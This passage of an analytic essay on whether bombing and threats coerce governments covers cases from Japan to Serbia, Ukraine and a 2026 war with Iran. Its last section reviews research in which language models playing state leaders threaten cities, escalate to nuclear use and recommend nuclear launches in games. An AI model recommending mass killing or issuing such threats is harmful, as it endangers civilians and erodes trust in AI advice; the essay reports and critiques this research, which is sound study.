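Japan is the harder case, because its government did surrender and its leaders did worry about unrest. But the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that the search for peace began well before most people lost confidence. In February 1944, Rear Admiral Takagi finished a secret study that recommended an immediate compromise peace, based on Japan's political, economic and military position. When General Tojo's cabinet fell that July, after the loss of Saipan, few ordinary Japanese yet doubted that they would win. Officials, managers and professionals lost confidence earlier than everyone else, possibly because they knew more about the defeats.

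The government was also badly informed about public opinion. Until the last months of the war, police reports on morale hardly circulated, because officials feared that bad news would provoke zealots in the army. Suzuki's government started asking Domei for reports and appointed a commission to study morale only in the spring and summer of 1945.

Suzuki needed to know whether the people would accept a surrender and whether they would support an army coup to prevent one. Low morale was reassuring on both points. The peace faction counted on it to protect them against a popular coup, so civilian misery made surrender safer for them, as well as making it more dangerous to continue the war. In the extended version of Pape's formula, this would lower S, the extra loss that leaders expect from giving in.

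The atomic bombs could not have made Japan surrender by turning the public against the war. The government largely confined the news to the areas around Hiroshima and Nagasaki for a time, so most Japanese learned what had happened too late to pressure their leaders.

The Survey concludes that falling morale did not defeat Japan, though it was one important factor among several, was becoming more important by August, and might have become critical within a few more months. That last point is a guess, as is the Survey's confident claim that Japan would have surrendered by November anyway. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, but their government fought on for well over a year. Morale can evidently fall a long way without changing policy, and when it does matter, it seems to do so by changing what a few powerful people think they can get away with.

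### Demands that threaten survival

Those few people also have to consider what will happen to them if they surrender. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun (2015) studied thirty crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. The United States chose coercion in 23 of them, and Haun found that it failed about half the time. Weak threats can't easily explain this poor record, because the United States could do enormous damage to any of these opponents.

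Haun argues that coercion failed most often when the United States demanded something that threatened the weaker state's survival. A strong attacker is tempted to demand a great deal, such as a change of government, because it could impose it by force. But a ruler who expects to lose everything by complying has little reason to comply, however much the bombing hurts. Grieco applied this argument to Iran in February 2026, when President Trump was in effect seeking regime change. Horowitz and Reiter's finding that air campaigns succeed less often when the attacker demands new leaders also supports Haun's argument.

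Planners sometimes hope that the officials and officers around a ruler will save themselves by turning against him. In *The Air Power Illusion*, Pape argues that before doing so, these insiders would have to believe both that their ruler can't protect them and that someone else can. Aircraft alone can seldom provide that other protection. Saddam Hussein's senior supporters did not defect in 1991, although American aircraft struck nearly 250 targets connected with the regime. Pape thinks many German leaders stayed out of the July 1944 plot against Hitler partly because they feared that the occupiers would hang them for war crimes.

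Counting failures may make coercion look less effective than it is. *On Death Ground* (Haun 2010), a dissertation that tests the theory on 116 cases, points out that a great power may make a demand it expects to be refused, because the refusal will help justify a war it already wants. Such a failure is weak evidence of what a more modest demand would have achieved.

### Promises the target does not believe

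Even a modest demand can fail if the target expects another to follow. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue that military strength makes an attacker's threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe, since a stronger attacker can more easily make further demands. Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma. Pauly argues that targets often resist because they expect punishment whatever they do, and that an attacker's efforts to make its threats more convincing may add to that fear.

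A harsher bombing campaign could fail where a milder one would have worked. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a government expects 60 units of harm from holding out. Giving in would bring 20 units if the attacker keeps its promise and 120 if it does not. If the government sees a 30 per cent chance that the attacker will break its word, the expected harm from giving in is 50, so it concedes. Now suppose the attacker bombs more brutally instead, raising the harm from holding out to 80. If the brutality also convinces the government that the chance of a broken promise is 70 per cent, the expected harm from giving in rises to 90, and the government fights on.

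Iraq in the 1990s is an example of a weak assurance. The United Nations had imposed sanctions on Iraq and required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met those obligations. Saddam Hussein could reasonably conclude that full cooperation with the inspectors would not get the sanctions lifted.

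Japanese civilians had little faith in American restraint either. When the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey asked what they had expected if Japan lost, 68 per cent mentioned things like brutality, starvation, enslavement or annihilation, and only 4 per cent had expected good treatment. Their government's propaganda had encouraged these fears. Bombing could make civilians more afraid of the war, but it did not reduce their fear of defeat, which helped to keep them going even as they lost hope of winning.

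Historians can rarely show that a government would have given in if it had trusted the attacker more, because a leader who is unwilling to meet the demand has good reason to claim distrust anyway. Distrust is most convincing as an explanation when the demand is clear and limited but the attacker has said, or shown, that meeting it will not be enough.

### Prague, 1939

Governments have sometimes surrendered soon after their cities were attacked or threatened. In Berlin in the early hours of 15 March 1939, Hitler told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that German troops would invade at six that morning. Hermann Göring, the commander of the German air force, threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, and Hitler's doctor gave him an injection. Hácha then had his government order the army not to resist, and shortly before four o'clock he signed a declaration placing the Czech people under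 German protection.

Hácha gave up his country's independence before any bombs fell. But Czechoslovakia had already lost its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland in 1938. Slovakia had broken away the day before, and German troops had begun to occupy the industrial area around Ostrava that evening. No ally was going to help. Göring said at his trial in Nuremberg that he had made the bombing threat to speed things up, and it probably did no more than that. Without it, the German army would still have taken Prague, perhaps after some bloodshed.

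Hácha's collapse looks more like the broken nerve Douhet predicted than the careful weighing of losses Schelling described. But a calmer president would have faced the same choice between a bloodless occupation and a bloody one.

### Rotterdam, 1940

Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940. By the 13th, its troops had broken through the main Dutch defensive line in the east, and its tanks had joined the paratroopers holding the bridges south of Rotterdam. French reinforcements had failed to stop them, and Queen Wilhelmina and her government had left for London.

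On 14 May the Germans threatened to destroy Rotterdam unless its garrison surrendered. The two sides were still exchanging messages when the bombers arrived. Some turned back when they saw recall flares, but the rest destroyed the city centre, killing more than 800 people and leaving about 80,000 homeless. Rotterdam surrendered that afternoon. The Germans then threatened to bomb Utrecht too, and by the evening General Henri Winkelman, the Dutch commander-in-chief, had decided to surrender everywhere except in the province of Zeeland, where French troops were still fighting.

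The Dutch surrender in 1940 counts as coerced under Pape's first test, because Winkelman still had troops who could fight and chose to stop them partly to spare other cities. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey is therefore too simple when it mentions the Low Countries as an example of plain conquest, in which a country is overrun and has no alternatives to debate. The bombing very probably brought the Dutch surrender forward, but perhaps by only a few days, because Winkelman had no realistic hope of holding the country.

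The demand was also narrower than it looks, because Winkelman surrendered only the army. The Dutch government, whose members had the most to lose from a German occupation, had already escaped to London and stayed in the war with its navy and colonies.

### Tehran, 1988

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980 and had attacked each other's cities several times. From the end of February to 20 April 1988, Iraq fired nearly 200 missiles at Iranian cities, most of them at Tehran. Much of the capital's population fled, and many feared that the next missiles would carry poison gas, which Iraq was already using on the battlefield. On 18 July Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution, a decision its Supreme Leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, compared to drinking poison.

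The missiles seem unlikely to have been the main cause, since Iran held out while they were falling and gave in three months after they stopped. In those months Iran was losing on the ground. Iraq recaptured the Faw peninsula in April and then drove the Iranians out of most of the other Iraqi territory they held. The US Navy also sank or damaged several Iranian warships in April, and on 3 July an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Many Iranians took this as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war fully.

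In a letter to Iranian officials at the time, made public in 2006, Khomeini explained the decision largely in military terms. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards had told him that Iran could expect no victories for five years, and would need far more troops, tanks and aircraft even then. Like Emperor Hirohito's statements, the letter was meant to persuade, but its account fits the order of events well. The missiles probably helped by wearing down public support, and the threat of gas may have continued to worry Tehran after the attacks stopped.

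Iran faced much smaller demands than the Czechs or the Dutch had. The resolution required both sides to stop fighting and withdraw to the recognised border. Iran had to abandon its aim of overthrowing Saddam Hussein, but it kept its territory and its government.

### What these surrenders have in common

In all three cases, the target's military position was hopeless or rapidly getting worse before its leaders gave in. They also had no good way to protect the threatened cities, though Iran could fire missiles back at Baghdad. Suffering, or the fear of it, could then add to the pressure to give in, because the leaders had little left to gain by holding out. Nakao's model predicts that punishment will work in this situation, and Pape's formula implies the same when resistance has almost no chance of success.

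The demands did not have to be modest. Iran got fairly mild terms, but Germany demanded the end of Czechoslovakia and the surrender of the Dutch army, and got both. Hácha had no chance of saving his state by resisting, so Haun's finding about survival seems to need a qualification. A demand that threatens a state's survival gives it a strong reason to resist only while resistance offers some chance of surviving.

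Each surrender also left the country's leaders with some kind of future. Hácha stayed on as president under German control, the Dutch government was safe in London, and the Islamic Republic survived. Hitler could expect nothing comparable in 1945. Japan's leaders argued over whether the Byrnes reply left them a future, and they accepted the reply only after the Emperor decided that the throne would probably be safe.

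## Do attacks on power grids and leaders coerce better than attacks on cities?

Most of the campaigns described so far hit whole towns, partly because bombers could rarely hit anything smaller. Guided weapons can hit a single transformer or a single office. Some air power theorists therefore argue that an attacker can now coerce a government by cutting off its electricity and fuel, or by killing its leaders, without killing many civilians.

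Before the Second World War, instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School already taught that a modern war economy is so interconnected that a few accurate strikes could bring it down. John Warden, the retired colonel who thought Pape undervalued attacks on leadership, later extended this idea to the whole enemy state. According to War on the Rocks, he drew the state as five rings, with leaders at the centre, then essentials such as power and fuel, then infrastructure, then the population, and the armed forces on the outside. Aircraft can attack the centre first. Byman and Waxman (2000), in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, quote his prediction that most states will make concessions once an attacker destroys their power supply or puts it under enough pressure, "unless the stakes in the war are very high".

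Cutting off a city's electricity is still punishment, though it can also be denial if it shuts down the air defences. This milder punishment could work better than burning the city because it leaves the attacker with plenty still to threaten, as Schelling advised. A democracy can also keep it up more easily, since its voters may not tolerate mass killing. But people can adapt to losing electricity, as the North Vietnamese did with portable generators.

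### Serbia, 1999

In early 1999 Serbian forces were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. NATO wanted the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to sign an agreement negotiated at Rambouillet, in France, which would have sharply restricted those forces and brought in NATO troops. He refused, and NATO began bombing on 24 March. NATO fought the war without ground troops, which makes it unusually useful evidence about air power.

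NATO started with a short list of mostly military targets and widened it when Milosevic did not give in. *The Conflict over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001), a study for the US Air Force, lists the damage in Serbia by 2 June, including fifty road and rail bridges, both oil refineries, fourteen industrial plants and nine major power facilities. The attacks of 22 May alone reportedly cut off about 70 per cent of Serbia's electricity, and many towns also lost running water. One Belgrade economist estimated that the bombing had put 600,000 people out of work. The whole campaign killed roughly 500 civilians, far fewer than a single large fire raid on Japan.

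On 3 June Milosevic accepted NATO's terms, which differed somewhat from those he had refused.

| | Rambouillet | Settlement of June 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian forces in Kosovo | A severely restricted presence | All had to leave |
| NATO troops | Access to the whole of Yugoslavia | Access to Kosovo only |
| Kosovo's future | A referendum, as the Serbs read the text | No mention of a referendum |
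| Civilian oversight | Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe | United Nations |

The last three changes let Milosevic claim a partial victory, although Serbia had lost control of the province. NATO's success was also limited, because Serbian forces drove almost a million Kosovo Albanians from their homes during the 78 days of bombing, which NATO had gone to war to prevent.

Damage to the Serbian army explains little of Milosevic's decision to give in. The army hid its tanks and guns so well that most survived, and its commander in Kosovo apparently sent Milosevic cheerful reports throughout the war. This fits poorly with Pape's emphasis on denial, though he points to the threat of a ground invasion. The Russians had told Milosevic that one was coming, and an invading army might have gone on to Belgrade and arrested him. But NATO had not agreed to invade, and would have needed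 two or three months to assemble the troops. Hosmer therefore treats the invasion threat as a lesser worry, while Byman and Waxman count it among the main causes.

The loss of Russian support probably mattered more. Milosevic had expected Moscow to press NATO into offering better terms, much as Togo had hoped Moscow would help Japan get better terms. But on 2 June the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, came to Belgrade to present terms that Russia had endorsed. Milosevic said afterwards that if Serbia had rejected them, NATO would have felt free to begin "even more massive bombing".

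Hosmer thinks Milosevic surrendered mainly because Serbia's leaders expected NATO to destroy their remaining bridges, factories, telephone systems and power stations. A long power cut would have threatened the heating in three-quarters of Serbian homes by winter. Milosevic had just given up Kosovo, so he had an obvious reason to say that he had no choice, and Hosmer admits that without Serbian documents any account of his motives is somewhat speculative. But other Serbian officials gave the same explanation at the time, and it fits the date of the decision better than the threat of invasion does.

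Serbia's leaders overestimated how far NATO was willing to go. NATO's own commanders complained that politicians kept vetoing targets in Belgrade, and the war might have lasted longer if Serbia's leaders had known about these limits. Hosmer also doubts that hitting Belgrade hard on the first night would have ended the war as quickly as some air commanders believed, because it might have done so much damage that the leaders had little left to lose.

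The bombing also changed Serbian politics, though it didn't cause the revolt Douhet imagined. At first Serbs rallied to Milosevic. After about a month people grew tired and anxious, and the mayors of two towns called for a quick peace. Some of Milosevic's associates, several of whom owned factories that NATO was bombing, began lobbying his wife. By June he could make concessions that might have driven him from power in March, and nobody demonstrated against the settlement. In the extended version of Pape's formula, the bombing raised what Milosevic stood to lose by resisting and lowered S, what he stood to lose by giving in.

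Serbia is the best case for coercing a government through its infrastructure, though the infrastructure attacks did not work alone. Byman and Waxman sensibly treat the explanations for Milosevic's concession as compatible. The bombing was more frightening once Russia had stopped trying to end it, and losing Russia's support would have mattered less without the bombing. Milosevic could also meet the demand and stay in power, which he did for another sixteen months, until he lost an election and resigned.

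### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's electricity system in October 2022, just before winter, using missiles and cheap explosive drones. It has attacked the system repeatedly since then, and in 2024 it destroyed many power stations and the substations that distribute their electricity. Ukrainians have lived through long blackouts in freezing weather. Repair crews, generators, imported electricity and Western air defences have kept the system running, and the government has not accepted Russia's terms.

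The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has polled Ukrainians during the attacks, whereas Germans and Japanese were surveyed after the war. Its executive director, Anton Grushetskyi, reported the recent results in two releases, *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts* (2026) and *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (2026). For both surveys, KIIS called adults on randomly generated mobile numbers throughout government-controlled Ukraine.

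| Survey | Question, in outline | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Russia is shelling cities. Should Ukraine fight on even if this continues, or negotiate as soon as possible, even if that means concessions? | 86% fight on; 10% negotiate |
| 21 August–10 September 2026 (1,003 people) | If Russia tries to cut off electricity, heating and sewage this winter, should Ukraine keep resisting even if some people go without for a time, or accept any Russian demand, even if it amounts to defeat? | 77% resist; 12% accept; 11% unsure |
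| 21 November–2 December 2026 (1,026 people) | How much longer are you ready to endure the war? | 55% as long as necessary; 24% half a year or less; 2% a year; 18% unsure |
| Same survey (about a third of the sample) | Would you accept giving up the rest of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, in return for Western security guarantees? | 61% no; 33% yes; 6% unsure |

KIIS changed the question between the two surveys, so the fall from 86 to 77 per cent can't be read as a trend. In 2022 the alternative to fighting was to negotiate and make some concessions, but by 2026 it was to accept whatever Russia demanded, which is much harder to choose. Resolve may therefore have fallen by more than nine points.

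The question about endurance is a better guide, since KIIS has asked it repeatedly. In January 2026, during a cold winter of blackouts, 65 per cent of respondents were ready to endure as long as necessary. The share was 62–63 per cent in October and 55 per cent by the end of November. Sampling error is about four points in each survey, so the drop of seven or eight points since October is probably real. Most of those who changed their answer seem to have become unsure. The undecided share rose from 11–13 per cent to 18 per cent, while the share who would endure only half a year or less rose from 21 to 24 per cent, which could be chance. Grushetskyi suggests that Russian attacks, the cold and political events at home and abroad may all have contributed.

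An earlier result from Kyiv points the other way. Russia had been hitting the city with ballistic missiles since April, yet the share of residents ready to endure as long as necessary rose from 61 to 69 per cent by early August. Grushetskyi concludes that the strikes strengthened people's resolve, but the share also rose in the country as a whole, so something other than the missiles on Kyiv could explain the increase.

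### How far to trust the Ukrainian polls

KIIS could not interview people in occupied territory and did not interview those who have gone abroad since the February 2022 invasion. People who found the war hardest to bear may be more likely to have left, as in the bombed German towns. Supporters of the war may also be more willing to talk to a pollster, and others may hesitate to tell a stranger on the telephone that they would surrender. Grushetskyi acknowledges that war adds some systematic error to the usual margin of error.

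But fear of speaking out can't explain the whole result. Among people willing to tell the interviewer that they did not trust President Zelensky, 65 per cent still wanted to keep resisting, while 20 per cent would accept any Russian demand. Even if everyone who was unsure in the September survey secretly wanted to give in, that side would have had only 23 per cent, so only a very large bias could hide a majority for surrender.

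A poll also can't show what a government will do, as the German case shows. But Ukraine's leaders have more reason to listen to voters than Hitler did, so the polls probably reflect some of the pressure on them. For now, that pressure is mostly against large concessions.

In an experiment that bears on assurance, KIIS's late November survey had each person hear one of three versions of the Donbas proposal. The basic version did not describe the guarantees, and 61 per cent rejected it. In the second, the guarantees would come only after Ukraine had withdrawn, and the American ones excluded troops and free weapons; 75 per cent rejected it. In the third, Western troops would arrive first, with a duty to repel any new Russian attack; 51 per cent rejected it and 42 per cent accepted.

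Each version went to only 320–355 people, with a margin of error of about seven points, but the gap between 75 and 51 is far too large to be due to chance. A more believable promise of safety changed opinion about the concession by 24 points. Opinion about the same concession hardly changed between October and late November, although Russia kept attacking civilians.

Warden's own exception probably explains much of the difference between Serbia and Ukraine. Serbia was fighting for a province, while many Ukrainians believe they are fighting for their country's existence. Serbia had also lost its only powerful backer, while Ukraine still had allies who supplied weapons. Serbia's leaders surrendered because they expected much worse than they had yet experienced. After four years of attacks on their grid, Ukrainians already know how terrible another winter of them would be.

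### Killing Iran's Supreme Leader

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested attacks on leaders more directly. It mixed decapitation with denial and attacks on infrastructure, and the Americans later added a naval blockade, so it is not a pure test of punishment. The Americans' aims also shifted. At first they focused on Iran's missiles, navy and nuclear programme and sounded as if they wanted a new government, but later they put more emphasis on reopening a shipping lane.

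The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other senior officials. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar, explains in his Just Security analysis of the war that decapitation works best against a single dominant leader who is hard to replace. In Iran, much of the power lay in institutions, above all the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that protects the regime and has a large role in the economy. The Corps survived, and Schmitt thinks it may have become stronger.

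In early March, before Iran had chosen its new leader, Pape said that trying to topple governments with air power alone "has never worked", according to CBS News' *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns*. He added that such attacks stir up nationalism and usually produce a more hard-line leader. By most accounts Mojtaba is at least as hard-line as his father, so the prediction held up fairly well, although nobody knows whom the clerics would have chosen if Khamenei had died of natural causes.

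Pape's claim is about air power alone. Smith (2026), in *Regime Change from the Sky*, argues that the rule against changing regimes from the air has become a cliché, since bombing helped to bring down the Taliban in 2001 and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011. But in both countries local forces on the ground were ready to take over, and Libya then broke up among rival militias. Iran had dissent and occasional unrest but no organised opposition that could seize power. Smith is right that air power can help to remove a government, but for Iran his argument leads to much the same conclusion as Pape's.

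President Trump preferred the example of Venezuela, where American forces had captured President Nicolás Maduro and an interim leader then cooperated with Washington. That suggests that removing a leader can change a government's policy if the successor is willing to make a deal. But the United States used soldiers in Venezuela and had some control over who replaced Maduro, while an air strike gave it no such control in Tehran. Schmitt notes that American forces have often avoided killing enemy leaders, partly so that someone with authority remains to make peace.

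Trump also demanded "unconditional surrender" in early March and called on Iranians to overthrow their government. After Khamenei's death, these statements gave his successors little reason to think they would survive if they complied. Haun found this kind of demand the most likely to fail.

### Two ways of judging the war with Iran

American officials judged the campaign mainly by what it had destroyed. On 13 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told journalists that American and Israeli aircraft had struck over 15,000 targets and that Iran could no longer make ballistic missiles (Olay, 2026, *Hegseth Says Iran's Defense Industrial Base Nearing Complete Destruction*). The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April. The White House announced in *Peace Through Strength* (2026) that American forces had met Trump's objectives in 38 days and that Iran had agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz,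 through which oil tankers leave the Persian Gulf.

This is a reasonable way to judge brute force against missiles, ships and factories. The campaign did real damage, and even Schmitt calls it tactically impressive. But some of the results remain uncertain by this standard. Trump said strikes in June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability, yet his administration was bombing Iran again within a year, and inspectors still can't verify where much of its enriched uranium is.

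Surrender, a new government and an open strait all depended on Iranians' choices, so destroying targets could at most make these outcomes more likely. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) compared the results at the ceasefire with everything officials had said they wanted, including unconditional surrender, and found several possible gaps. Schmitt was harsher in August, concluding that five months of almost unopposed air power had caused great destruction without making Iran comply.

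Maximilian Bremer, a retired US Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco argue in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) that the United States won a war of destruction high above Iran but lost a war of disruption near the surface. Iran used missiles and drones costing tens of thousands of dollars apiece to make the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for ordinary shipping. War-risk insurance effectively collapsed, and hundreds of ships were stuck in the Gulf. The same weapons forced American carriers, refueling tankers and stealth fighters to operate from farther away, where they could still bomb Tehran but were too distant to protect ships in the 21-mile-wide strait.

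Iran was therefore running its own punishment campaign, which hurt consumers by raising the price of fuel. Bremer and Grieco think it worked because people put up with sudden devastation better than with chronic inconvenience. Ukraine is a strong counterexample, since its people have put up with years of blackouts. Their other reason, that Iran was fighting for survival and the United States was not, is more convincing. In Pape's formula, when the benefit of resisting (B) is small, even a modest cost can push the value of resisting (R) below zero.

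On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum meant as a step towards ending the war. Bremer and Grieco considered the emerging deal a draw at best for the United States. Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, claimed that the Americans had signed "out of desperation", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ghalibaf claims US suffered defeat after agreeing to MoU*. The memorandum's deadline passed in mid-August without a settlement. Berger (2026) notes in *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* that Iran was by then asking for more than it had in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump rejects return to June MoU terms, Hormuz tensions escalate* reports that Trump had lost interest in the June terms too.

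Since then neither side has coerced the other. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that the talks were still stalled and both sides were still launching strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News.

The closure of the strait is less complete than when Bremer and Grieco wrote. The US military said in December that it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, though attacks on tankers continued. It had also turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels to enforce its blockade of Iran. Trump argues that the blockade is choking Iran's economy and that he needs neither a deal nor more bombing. He may prove right about the blockade, but if Iran gives in, it will be hard to credit the strike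 that killed Khamenei nine months earlier.

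## Do AI models in simulated wars threaten cities, and do the threats work?

Since 2024, researchers have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in charge of governments in simulated crises. In the most relevant experiment, models often threatened to destroy cities but almost never chose to do it, and no opponent ever made a concession. However, the rules of the game explain much of this, and both sides were AI models.

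### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. One state had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. The scenarios included a race for scarce minerals and a plot to overthrow the government. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

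On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number but showed the models only the descriptions.

| Level reached | Description | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
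|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or above | At least announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or above | At least a tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above | At least targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 0% | 7% | 14% |

(A game between two copies of a model counts twice, so each percentage is out of 14.)

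The figure of 95 per cent often given in news reports can mean two different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but this figure may be slightly too high. A threat against cities ranks above a tactical strike on the ladder, so a game could count as nuclear use even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three such threats made before any nuclear strike.

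### Military targets or cities?

At least one side threatened cities in 76 per cent of games. A full attack on population centres happened only three times, once deliberately. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the prompt, the enemy was about to launch and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. The other two were accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into all-out attacks.

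The models also wrote about civilians differently. Claude often threatened cities but never went further. In one game it reasoned that the threat would show resolve "without actually using strategic weapons", which is close to Schelling's advice to hold the power to hurt in reserve. Gemini threatened a "full strategic nuclear launch against Alpha's population centers". Payne writes that GPT-5.2 never explicitly threatened civilians, and the model described its tactical strikes as avoiding them. But GPT-5.2 beat Claude in one game by choosing the action described as targeting major cities and demanding surrender, which is effectively a threat against civilians.

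GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models and typically peaked at level 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, it won six of eight and typically peaked at 900. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made it reluctant to escalate except when it faced certain defeat. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference.

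### How the opponents responded

Eight of the thirty actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent). Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear moves, including signals. For moves at or above tactical nuclear use, the rate was 18 per cent according to the paper's main text and 14 per cent (four cases in 28) according to its appendix.

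These rates suggest that threats seldom worked, but they are hard to interpret. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, yet the 208 cases include opponents that carried on as before. De-escalation is also a weak test of success, since a model that went from a nuclear strike to a full-scale invasion would pass it. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to follow through, so the total mostly reflects that model's results. Claude followed through more often, but its threats did hardly any better, at 29 per cent. Judging what the threats achieved would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. The counts also combine threats against cities with threats against armies, so they can't show which worked better.

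### Rules that rewarded escalation

After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions' numbers. A five-point lead won the game outright, and 86 per cent of games ended that way. A threat against cities counted as 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon, and as 850 after that. A full-scale conventional assault counted as 80, so the gap between the two was 270 before the first nuclear strike and 770 after it. The models were not shown these numbers, but they were shown who gained territory each turn.

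A game between two copies of Claude shows how a threat could win under these rules. One copy was almost four points behind after five turns. On the seventh turn it threatened the enemy's cities, while the other copy threatened only military forces. The difference helped the first copy win, though the other had not surrendered or agreed to anything. The program moved the border whatever the opponent decided, which is closer to brute force than to compellence, though Payne describes nuclear escalation as compellence because it gained territory.

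Civilian deaths had no direct effect on the score either. The program tracked territory and military forces, but not how many people had died or how much more suffering a population could bear. The civilian part of C, the cost of resistance in Pape's formula, appeared only in what the models wrote. A punishment campaign could therefore succeed only if a model accepted a worse score to spare imaginary civilians.

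The prompts also made conceding look disastrous. In one scenario, backing down would set off a wave of defections by allies. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders. Haun found real governments least likely to give in when a demand threatened their survival, so the models' refusal is not surprising. Payne finds it "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose. That is possible, but surrendering lost the game at once, so the models had little reason to do it before they were beaten.

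Payne also gave the leaders personalities. One was cautious and worried about his image, while the other was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Payne answers the criticism that these roles created the differences between models by pointing out that each model played both leaders and kept its own recognisable style. This is a good answer, but the roles, and a setting modelled on the Cold War, may still have made all the models more aggressive.

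### Older models and newer tests

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five older models play several invented nations. All five escalated unpredictably. They tended to start arms races but rarely used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which names GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat among the models.

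*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises another early study, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their decisions.

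Nuclear use was rare in the 2024 experiments and nearly universal in Payne's. The games were too different to conclude from this that newer models are simply more warlike. Later research has made this clearer by changing the design.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, filled in the names of real countries, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could do nothing, or could threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of these questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.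 The questions did not specify whether the weapons would hit troops or cities, and no opponent responded to the models' choices.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a much harsher game. Each model advised a nuclear power on the last move against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. The prompt stressed that the power's leaders expected to win, did not mention civilians, and said that a launch would eliminate the enemy with no risk of retaliation. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in all 90 of its English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 93 per cent of runs when the sides were level, and in 40 per cent when its side was already winning easily.

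When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the same prompt in Japanese, these rates fell to 17 per cent and zero. With the English prompt, telling the model to do all its reasoning in English raised the launch rate in the easily won game from 40 to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 per cent. In the 30 English runs of that game without either instruction, the model launched in one of the 13 where its reasoning used words such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. A launch here is brute force rather than a threat, so the results show how readily models recommend mass killing in a game, but not whether threats work.

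All three of the 2026 studies described so far tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in all of Touchent's English runs and reached it in all of Payne's games with a deadline, but almost never chose it in Jensen and colleagues' test, so the model alone cannot explain the difference.

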